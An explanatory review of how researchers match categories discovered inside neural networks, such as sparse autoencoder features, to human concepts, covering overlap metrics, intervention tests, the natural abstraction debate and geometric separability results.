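# Matching the categories AI models discover to human concepts

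## What a discovered category is and what it means to match it to a concept

Machine-learning models form categories that nobody gave them. A network trained on unlabelled photographs or text learns to treat some inputs alike and others differently, and these differences appear in the numbers it computes before producing its output. Researchers use several methods to group inputs by these numbers. They then look at the members of each group and try to give it a name, such as "photos of dogs", "text in Arabic script" or "years in the 1980s".

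A discovered category is any grouping of inputs that a model or an algorithm forms without human labels. A human concept is a category that people already use and can name, and experiments usually represent it with a set of annotated examples. Matching them means finding a name for the discovered category and then checking whether the name fits. The check matters because people want to act on the names. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) list safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as possible uses, and warn that an explanation can be appealing but wrong.

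### Activations and clusters

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at one layer for one input is called the activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron contributes one number, so every token (a word or a piece of one) gives a list of 512 numbers at that layer. We can think of this list as a point in a space with 512 axes, where inputs that the network handles similarly should lie near each other.

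Clustering is a simple way to find categories in such a cloud of points. The standard algorithm, k-means, has three steps:

1. Choose k points as starting centres.
2. Assign every activation to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its activations, and go back to step 2 until no assignment changes.

Suppose k-means starts with the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, k = 2, and poorly chosen centres at 1 and 2. The first pass leaves 1 on its own and groups 2, 9 and 10, whose mean is 7. On the second pass, 2 joins 1 because it is closer to 1 than to 7, and the algorithm settles on {1, 2} and {9, 10}. The algorithm uses no labels, but the analyst chooses k. Adding centres can keep tightening the fit until each point is its own cluster, so the analyst cannot work out the number of categories from the fit alone. k-means also puts every input in exactly one cluster, so a photo of a dog on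 a beach cannot belong to both a dog cluster and a beach cluster.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

One could skip clustering and treat each neuron as a category containing the inputs that make it fire (take a value above zero). But many neurons are hard to name. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image network that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that fires for several things people consider unrelated is called polysemantic.

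The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several properties is superposition. A network represents more properties of its inputs than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, so every neuron takes part in many combinations. This works as long as few properties are present at once. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that mixed neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for all its properties. For example, if two neurons each represent one property, rotating the two properties' directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost.

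Training can even favour mixing directly. Bricken and colleagues show this with an imaginary model that has a single on-off neuron. Four kinds of input occur equally often, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

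Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing after training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a (usually longer) list f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from f:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small over a large sample of activations:

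loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every entry of f above zero, at a rate λ that the researcher sets. The intuition, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give in *Position*, is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single text or image contains very few, so a list that is mostly zeros has some chance of matching concepts. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest entries.

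Each entry of f is a feature, which can be described by the inputs that make it fire and the direction (a column of W₂) that it adds to the rebuilt activation. Nothing in the loss refers to human concepts, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a language model. In the run they examined most closely, which had 4,096 features, one feature responded to Arabic script. Such script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No neuron responded in the same way; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders trained on an image network found curve detectors that were missing among its neurons, and split some polysemantic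 neurons into cleaner parts. Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and in the language model the 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes to prediction.

Researchers may also have given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that could carry the choice between "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. About 200 neurons were enough when every other neuron in these layers was held at its average value, and this number is similar to that for autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had measured neurons at the layer's output, after a further mixing step, and measuring them before that step made the sets roughly a hundred times smaller. The test counts how many neurons a behaviour needs, but it doesn't show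 how many of them match a named human concept.

### Measuring overlap: a feature that fires on dogs

Philosophers distinguish the extension of a concept, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning. In the standard example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to roughly the same animals but mean different things. Anyone who interprets a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it is comparing extensions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, accept this and define a concept as a set of data points. Huang and colleagues do much the same for text, taking "years between 2000 and 2003" to denote a set of strings such as "2000" and "2001".

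Once the discovered category and the human concept are both sets, we can count how many members they share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos show dogs, and a feature fires on 120 of the photos, 80 of which show dogs.

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Feature silent | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's photos that show dogs, 80/120 = 0.67. Recall is the share of the dog photos on which it fires, 80/100 = 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 80/(120 + 100) = 0.73. Intersection over union divides the number of photos in both sets by the number in either, 80/140 = 0.57. It gives lower numbers than F1 but ranks labels in the same order. If 120 photos were picked at random, about 12 would show dogs, for an F1 of 0.11. Accuracy would be a poor guide here because a feature that never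 fired would match the dog annotation on 900 photos, almost as many as the 940 this feature matches.

Papers use the terms "precision" and "recall" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "recall" for what is called precision here, and vice versa, because they treat the label as a prediction and the firing as the truth. Huang and colleagues do the same. F1 and intersection over union have the same value under either convention.

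An example from Oikarinen and colleagues gives a better reason to prefer those two measures. They imagine a neuron that fires for pets and test it on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on every dog, so "dog" gets a perfect score on one half of the comparison. Everything it fires on is an animal, so "animal" gets a perfect score on the other half. Intersection over union, which combines both halves, gives 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet".

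So is "dog" a fair label for a feature with an F1 of 0.73? It depends on the 40 other photos.

Suppose they show wolves and foxes, and the collection has 50 such photos in all. Then "canine" covers 150 photos, including all 120 on which the feature fires, and has an F1 of 0.89. "Dog" was too narrow, a mild error that is easy to fix.

It would be worse if the 40 photos showed empty parks, the 80 dogs were also in parks, and the 20 missed dogs were indoors. The feature would then be tracking parks, and anyone who relied on the label "dog" would be wrong about every dog indoors and every park without a dog.

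If the 40 photos show cars, most people would call the feature polysemantic. The label "dogs or cars" might score well, but it reads as a list. Zhang and colleagues caution that the firing set is itself a category, so a feature is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary. The dogs and cars might share a pattern that nobody has a word for.

Or the 40 photos might have nothing in common except that the feature fires on them faintly. The Arabic feature behaves a little like this. Arabic script accounts for 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98% of those on which its value exceeds 5. If a higher threshold removed 35 of the 40 stray photos and only 5 dog photos, F1 would rise to 0.83, and "dog" would be a good label for the feature when it fires strongly. The analyst chooses the threshold, as with k in k-means.

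Other features may fire on the 20 missed dogs. The Arabic feature, for example, misses some instances of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. For the dogs, the cause could be feature absorption, where a general feature does not fire because a more specific one does, or feature splitting, where several narrow features divide one concept among them.

### Changing the input, and changing the model

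The weakest of three standards for a match is that the feature and the concept pick out the same items in a fixed collection. In the parks case, this standard may not even separate the two candidates, since in some collections every dog stands in a park. The second standard requires the feature and the concept to still agree when the input changes. An experimenter could paint out the dog and leave the park, or move the dog to a sofa. If "dog" is the right label, the feature should be inactive on the first picture and active on the second.

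Huang and colleagues show that a wrong label can easily go undetected without such deliberate tests. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", and a scorer checks the label on the neuron's top examples plus five random texts. If 1% of texts contain "2001", there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five does, so the scorer will nearly always miss the error. Testing the neuron on sentences written to contain "2001" would expose the error immediately. Changing the collection of texts can be just as revealing. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which one coordinate of the language model BERT supported three confident but incompatible descriptions, one for each of three bodies of text.

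The third standard is whether the model uses the feature in its computation. A category can be present in the activations without the model using it, so testing for use requires changing the activation and observing the output. Huang and colleagues do this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on that prompt but give the neuron being tested the value it had when the year was 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

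They applied this kind of test to neurons of the model GPT-2 XL for which GPT-4 had written labels. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels had about as much effect as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model used those concepts but the labels identified the wrong neurons. The Arabic feature does better on this kind of test. When Bricken and colleagues removed it, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and when they fixed it at a high value, the model generated text that fitted the label.

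Shi and colleagues use a finer scale, with six levels of claim about a feature, from its being statistically present in an activation to an account that predicts the results of new interventions. The coarser division into extension, response to changed inputs and role in the computation is mostly enough for judging a label, provided one says which of the three a given test has checked.

### Starting from the word or from the feature

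The dog example started from a feature and searched for a word, but one can also start from a word and search for a feature. Zhang and colleagues call the first neuron interpretation and the second concept learning, and they show that the two can give different answers. In their illustration, three neurons each fire on every tiger, but one of them also fires on cars. Starting from "tiger" leads to that neuron, while starting from the neuron leads to "tiger or car". Similarly, if no other feature overlaps better with the dog photos, the dog feature is the best match for "dog", even if the best match for the feature is "canine".

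The direction makes a practical difference. Peng and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is known beforehand. Deciding whether a text mentions dogs starts from a known concept. On large tests of such tasks, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples have done better than sparse autoencoders. When the task is to find which concepts predict that people will click on a headline, the concept is the answer. They argue that autoencoders are strong at this kind of task because nobody has to name the candidate concepts in advance.

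Each direction of matching also has a weakness. A researcher who starts from a list of concepts will miss any feature that matches none of them. Starting from the features avoids this, but the researcher must then describe each one in words, and a person or language model asked for a label will nearly always supply one, whether or not a good one exists.

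## Arguments that learned and human categories should, or should not, coincide

Whether a discovered category has a good name depends partly on how many useful ways there are to divide the world. If there are only a few, a model trained to predict things will probably find the ones people use, and most of its categories will already have names. If there are many, any agreement must come from something the model and people have in common, such as their data.

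### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has made the best-known case that there are few good ways to divide the world into categories. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that drops most of a thing's detail and keeps the information relevant to other things. McDougall, in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of a gear, which is very complicated, but whose angle of rotation is enough to predict its effect on the rest of the machine. Likewise, an astronomer can treat a star as a point with a mass when predicting the motion of any planet around it.

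The natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims:

1. A few variables are enough to summarise how most systems affect things far away from them.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of other learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

In support of the first claim, Wentworth argues in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that science could hardly work as it does if such summaries were rare. This is a good reason to think that useful summaries exist, but the third claim needs more support, because two learners could find different useful summaries. McDougall uses John Maxwell's distinction between a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, under which there is a manageable set of good summaries, and a "unique" one, under which there is a single best summary that everybody finds.

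The argument for the second claim comes from how children learn words. A collection of 1,000 photos has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and a yes-or-no example can at best halve the number of candidates, so it would take about 1,000 examples to single out one subset. Babies need only a handful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies must therefore have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so the narrowing could come from the world or from the brain.

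Only the third claim matters for matching. In the discussion of his post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who have one won't have intuitive notions of snow that differ only very slightly. If he is right, a label that approximately describes a model's category is enough to identify it.

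### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell turned part of this into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent Λ has to account for everything the observations have in common, so that once we know Λ, one observation gives no further information about the other. They call this condition mediation:

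P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he happens to use. The theorem shows that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about a distant one.

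In the proof, anything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent can be computed from either observation, so they have it in common, and it can be computed from Bob's latent too. Conversely, if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be computable from any latent Bob chooses, it must be computable from X₁ and from X₂, because Bob could choose either one as his latent. Both trivially satisfy mediation.

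Suppose X₁ consists of two coin flips, s and a, and X₂ consists of s and a third flip, b. The shared flip s is a natural latent. Bob might instead use the pair (s, a), which also satisfies mediation. Alice can recover s from Bob's pair, but nobody can recover the pair from s. So if "dog" is a natural latent, a model's latents must contain enough information to recover it, but the model may also draw distinctions that people cannot express.

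The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. But Alice and Bob must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also shows only that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's. That function might be very complicated, so a sparse autoencoder need not have one feature for each natural latent. Whether people and neural networks actually use natural latents is an empirical question.

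### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has described the thoughts of AI systems as "utterly alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most of their disagreement comes from differing views on whether natural abstraction holds. If he assumes it fails, he reaches roughly Yudkowsky's conclusions. People could not faithfully convey instructions or values to an AI system, interpretability would give weak correlations at best, and a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about natural abstraction.

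Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects some agreement between AIs and humans on categories that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less agreement on categories to do with actions, and least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, an AI with nothing like effort might not have the category "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky counts human values as heavily reflective. He also suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether training can make an AI pursue a chosen goal, but Wentworth doubts this, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

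The two therefore agree more about dogs and electrons than Wentworth's summary suggests. They may even be fairly close on values. In the comments on McDougall's overview, Wentworth gives a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values themselves, because they differ so much between cultures. It is also unclear which concepts are reflective. One participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. Another objected that whether a couple counts as married depends on how much weight one gives to religion, law and custom.

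### Sensors, goals and shared data

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners converge on the same categories almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first can form a category for "blue". Limits on memory also matter, because a system with unlimited memory could treat every case separately and would need no categories.

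Goals also affect which categories a learner forms. The essay isolates their effect with a game in which players turn pixels black or white on a 6 × 6 grid. Two players see the same world through the same sensors and have the same memory. One scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores for black pixels in the inner 4 × 4 square and white ones around the rim. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "inner square" and "rim".

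The top half has 18 pixels and the inner square has 16, of which 8 are in the top half. Half of the inner square therefore lies in the top half, as does half of the whole grid, so knowing that a pixel is in the inner square doesn't help predict whether it is in the top half. The F1 is still 16/34, or 0.47, which could be mistaken for a partial match.

Wentworth replied in the comments that he agrees learners need mostly the same environment. He thinks different sensors only delay convergence, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful once they were capable enough. He says that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and the systems achieve them. Narrower systems, such as the players of the pixel game, would each use a subset of the natural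 abstractions.

This reply defends the hypothesis but makes it less useful for interpreting a particular model, which may use a different subset from ours or may not yet be capable enough to have converged. McDougall discusses image networks that rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. One reason McDougall suggests is that humans evolved with moving pictures as their input, not single snapshots. Wentworth adds in the comments that the networks' design favours repeating patterns. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that differences in data and design lead to different categories.

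People also differ from one another in the categories they use. A commenter on Wentworth's project post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists took the island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found bird's-eye maps very difficult. McDougall replies that all navigators may be choosing from the same discrete set of abstractions, according to their tools and aims. That would save the "useful" hypothesis but not the "unique" one.

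Today's models may also agree with people because people produced their training data: they took the photographs, wrote the text and decided what was worth recording. Another participant in the same discussion notes that training a network on pictures with English captions favours learning the categories of English, since they help to predict the captions. This kind of agreement is just as useful for labelling features, but we should expect less of it in a model trained on protein structures or particle collisions.

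### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's ideal forms. Their main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models on 1,024 images and their captions. The more capable the models, the more similar their activations appeared.

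Vision and language models have different neurons, so we compare which items each model represents as similar rather than comparing activations number by number. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each image, we list the ten other images nearest to it in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, then count how many of the listed images and captions belong to the same pair. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

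Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates such scores in two ways. First, CKA gives unrelated activations a score above zero, and that score grows with the length of the activations relative to the number of items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 30 layers each provide 900 chances for a high score, and larger models tend to have more layers. The team started by asking why two random, untrained models should look similar at all, according to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from their institute, EPFL.

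Their correction pairs the images with the wrong captions at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that unrelated pairs rarely exceed. A score s above τ then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and a score below τ becomes zero. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models agreed more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. The team therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

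The negative half of this result is now in doubt, so whether models converge globally is still an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend. Its threshold is set by the layers with the highest chance score, and in some model families that score grows with model size at least as fast as the real score. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance instead of picking the highest-scoring ones, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested.

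The positive half holds up better, but the amount of agreement is small. Shi, Han and colleagues also measured neighbour overlap on collections of different sizes. With 256 images, the median pair of vision and language models shared about 0.9 neighbours out of ten per item, compared with 0.4 by chance. With 16,384 images, they shared fewer than 0.1 out of ten. That is still about fourteen times chance, and the test is finer because the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer to one another than the ten nearest of 256. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap was roughly stable. The models' rough neighbourhoods seem to match, which is weak evidence that their boundaries around "dog" match too.

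### Gavagai, grue and cross-cutting kinds

Even perfect similarity scores would not establish what the activations represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the system is wrong about the horse, or "dog or horse in poor light", in which case it is right both times, and correlations are consistent with either meaning. Landau and Keren favour theories in which a state's meaning depends on what the rest of the system uses it for, which is a reason to intervene on features as well as observe them.

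W. V. O. Quine raised a similar problem about words in *Word and Object* (1960). A speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, but it might also mean its ears, the colour of its fur or the grass it is eating (Roads and Love, *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, 2019). More examples would rule out the grass but not "undetached rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is. Someone labelling a feature from its top examples faces much the same problem as someone translating "gavagai".

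In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman gives an example of two categories that fit the same observations but differ on unseen cases. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2050, and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that every emerald still in the ground on that date is blue.

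The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes the category seem artificial, but only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". The matching term "bleen" applies to blue things examined before 2050 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because we have a long record of using it in predictions.

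A neural network has a different record from ours. In the comments on McDougall's overview, Wentworth expects data to outweigh a learner's prior assumptions in nearly all cases, but no data from before 2050 can separate green from grue, so the choice between them depends on those assumptions. A network's assumptions come from its design and training. They may well favour green, as ours do, but Goodman's argument shows that the data alone cannot guarantee it.

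John Dupré and Muhammad Ali Khalidi challenge a different assumption, that the real categories in nature fit into a single hierarchy. Parasites and insects are both legitimate biological categories, and fleas belong to both. But tapeworms are not insects and honeybees are not parasites, so neither category contains the other. Dupré's "promiscuous realism" holds that there are many real ways to sort living things, and that which of them we should use depends on our purposes. For example, botanists long placed garlic in the lily family, a grouping that is not useful for cooking.

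On this view, a model could discover a real category that cuts across all of ours. Wentworth could accept much of this, since he allows that different learners use different natural abstractions. The disagreement is then about how many natural abstractions there are. If there are few, people will already have words for most of them.

### Aligning concept systems without labels

Roads and Love replied to Quine with an experiment based on his own suggestion that a word may get its meaning from its place in a whole system of concepts. They tested whether this place is distinctive enough to identify a concept.

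Suppose that in a body of text "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.8, "dog" and "car" 0.3, and "cat" and "car" 0.1. Among three unnamed groups of photos, A and C have a similarity of 0.7, B and C 0.4, and A and B 0.2. The only matching that keeps the similarities in the same order makes C the dogs, A the cats and B the cars, so the groups can be named without captions. If all the similarities were equal, every matching would fit equally well.

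Roads and Love built three such systems, one from 840 billion words of web text, one from about 9 million images and one from about 2 million sound clips. Concepts counted as similar if they tended to occur alongside the same other concepts. For any matching between two systems, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. They then sampled up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy and checked whether more accurate matchings had higher correlations.

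They did, and the relationship became much stronger as the number of concepts grew:

| Concepts in text and images | Correlation between a matching's accuracy and its alignment score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Ten concepts allow about 3.6 million matchings, and many wrong ones score better than the right one. In a larger system, each concept has more relations that help identify it. Adding sounds as a third system also helped, mostly when there were few concepts. The mistakes were also sensible, since swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups.

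This is good evidence that relations alone carry a lot of information about which concept is which, but weaker evidence that a model's own categories match ours. The image and sound systems came from annotations, so their categories were human from the start. A version built from a network's unlabelled processing of pixels also aligned fairly well with text, but it still had one item for each annotated class. Every test used only concepts present in both systems and assumed that each had exactly one partner, which a cross-cutting category does not have. The researchers also knew the right answers when they sampled the matchings, and left searching for the best matching to future work.

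### What each view predicts

If Wentworth is right, most of the features that a capable model relies on should have a short name, or at least be something people could learn. He compares unfamiliar AI concepts to snow, which islanders would recognise as a distinct thing on first seeing it, but he makes an exception for AI systems large enough to use concepts that don't fit in a human brain. Models trained separately should also arrive at many of the same categories. McDougall adds the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's prediction that models become harder to interpret as they outgrow very simple concepts, easier again as they approach human ones, and possibly harder once they go beyond them.

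If Yudkowsky is right, the quality of labels will depend on the subject. Features for animals or chemical elements could have excellent labels while features for the model's own processing have poor ones, so a high average score would not be very reassuring if most of the test concepts were physical objects. If sensors, goals and data determine a model's categories, labels should get worse as its training moves away from human life, and changing its goal should change its categories even when the data stay the same.

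Dupré's and Khalidi's arguments suggest that some features will overlap several human concepts without fitting any of them, and that no broader or narrower word will fit either. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim go further, arguing that people will need new words to understand AI. Goodman's argument applies even to a label with an F1 of 1, because a feature that has so far fired on every dog and on nothing else may still miss the dog in the next photo, or fire on a photo without one.

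## When a feature can match a concept: formal results and a test on a language model

A feature can match a concept only if the arrangement of the activations allows some feature to fire on the concept's members and nothing else, and if training then finds that feature. Zhang and colleagues study both requirements by proving when a matching feature can exist and then counting how often one does exist for a very simple kind of concept, the first letter of a word.

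### Detection, separation and approximation

A feature of a standard sparse autoencoder fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. It therefore fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Zhang and colleagues use the term "unit" for a single feature or a combination of features that must all fire at once. A combination fires where the regions of its features overlap.

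They define three kinds of match between a unit and a concept, from weakest to strongest:

1. Detection means that the unit fires on every member of the concept.
2. Separation means that it also fires on none of the non-members in the data.
3. Approximation means that the unit's region nearly coincides with the concept's region throughout the space, including places where there are no data.

Detection is easy, because a feature that always fires detects every concept. Separation corresponds to an F1 score of 1. Approximation matters for inputs not yet collected. A feature might separate the dogs from everything else in a set of photos while its region extends far into space that contains none of those photos, where a new, unusual photo could fall.

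### The geometry of a match

A single feature can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the members does not meet the convex hull of the non-members. The convex hull of some points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Writing D for the non-members, the condition for a finite set of data is

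Conv(C) ∩ Conv(D) = ∅

To see why, suppose a flat boundary has every member on one side and every non-member on the other. Any point between two members is then on the members' side, and so is their whole hull. The same holds for the non-members, so the hulls cannot meet. Conversely, if the hulls do not meet, we can find the closest pair of points, one in each hull, and put the boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them.

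Several features together can manage with a weaker condition, that no non-member lies inside the members' hull:

Conv(C) ∩ D = ∅

The non-members no longer have to be on the same side of one boundary, because each feature can cut off some of them.

Suppose a model arranges six cups of tea along one axis by temperature, at 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 90 °C. One feature with a threshold at 70 can separate the hot cups, at 80 and 90. No single feature can separate the drinkable cups, at 50 and 60, because the hull of the other cups runs from 10 to 90 and covers them. But a feature that fires above 35 and another that fires below 70 can separate them together. No number of features that must all fire together can separate the undrinkable cups, at 10, 20, 80 and 90, because their hull contains the drinkable ones. At best, an autoencoder of this type can give the cold cups one feature and the hot cups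 another.

The theorems cover standard autoencoders. The restriction does not always apply to Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the k largest entries for each input. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three features whose scores at a point x are 1, x + 2 and 2 − x, of which the autoencoder keeps two. It keeps the first feature at x = −2 and x = 2, where one of the other scores is 0, but not at x = 0, where both are 2. The first feature therefore fires at both ends and not in the middle, as a feature for undrinkable tea would have to. Such a feature may be easy to name, but its boundary depends on the other features' scores.

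A unit can approximate a concept as closely as we like only if the concept's region is convex, ignoring parts where inputs have zero probability. Concepts whose members lie along a curve can easily fail this condition. Even for a smooth convex region, the unit may need very many features. With m features in r dimensions, the theorem guarantees an error that shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this error takes twice as many features in three dimensions and 32 times as many in eleven.

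All these results concern whether suitable features could exist, but training may not find them. The condition for separation is also easy to satisfy with many dimensions and few examples. In n dimensions, a flat boundary can split n + 1 points in general position into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. We therefore learn little from finding that a handful of dog photos is separable, though a failure of separation is informative.

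Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on clusters of points in two dimensions to see both effects. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single feature of one standard autoencoder had an F1 of 0.41, and seven features together reached 0.89. A cluster at the edge needed only one feature in some autoencoders. In another, the best single feature scored 0.48 and three together came close to 1, although a single boundary would have been enough. A concept can therefore need several features because of its geometry or because the autoencoder was poorly trained.

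### Concept lattices

A concept can overlap several features, and vice versa. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, can organise these relations, starting from a table of objects and attributes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this approach defines a concept as a set of objects together with the attributes they share, whereas a purely extensional view defines it by the objects alone. Here the objects are inputs, and each attribute corresponds to a feature. An input has the attribute if the feature is active on it.

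Take four photos and three features:

| Photo | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | fires | | fires |
| Dog on a sofa | fires | fires | |
| Cat on a sofa | fires | fires | |
| Empty beach | | | fires |

To find the place of a concept, we list the features that fire on all its members, and then collect every photo on which all of those features fire. Only Feature 1 fires on both dogs, and it also fires on the cat. So the closest these features can get to "dog" is "pet". If we start with the two sofa photos instead, Features 1 and 2 fire on both, and on no other photo, so we end up with the set we started from. A set that passes this test is an extent, the list of features that goes with it is its intent, and the pair is a formal concept. The table has six:

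| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| All four photos | No features |
| The three pets | Feature 1 |
| The two beaches | Feature 3 |
| The two pets on sofas | Features 1 and 2 |
| The dog on a beach | Features 1 and 3 |
| No photos | All three features |

Ordering these pairs by whether one extent contains another gives the concept lattice. The dog on a beach lies below both the pets and the beaches, which could not happen in a tree. The overlap of two features represents "pet on a beach", though no single feature does.

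Feature 2 also lies below Feature 1, but this may not mean that the model has singled out pets on sofas as a kind of pet. Feature 2 may respond to any sofa, and the collection has no empty sofa to test this. In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic data, the features also formed a hierarchy, although the clusters had been given none. The regions for inner clusters in that hierarchy tended to include their outer neighbours.

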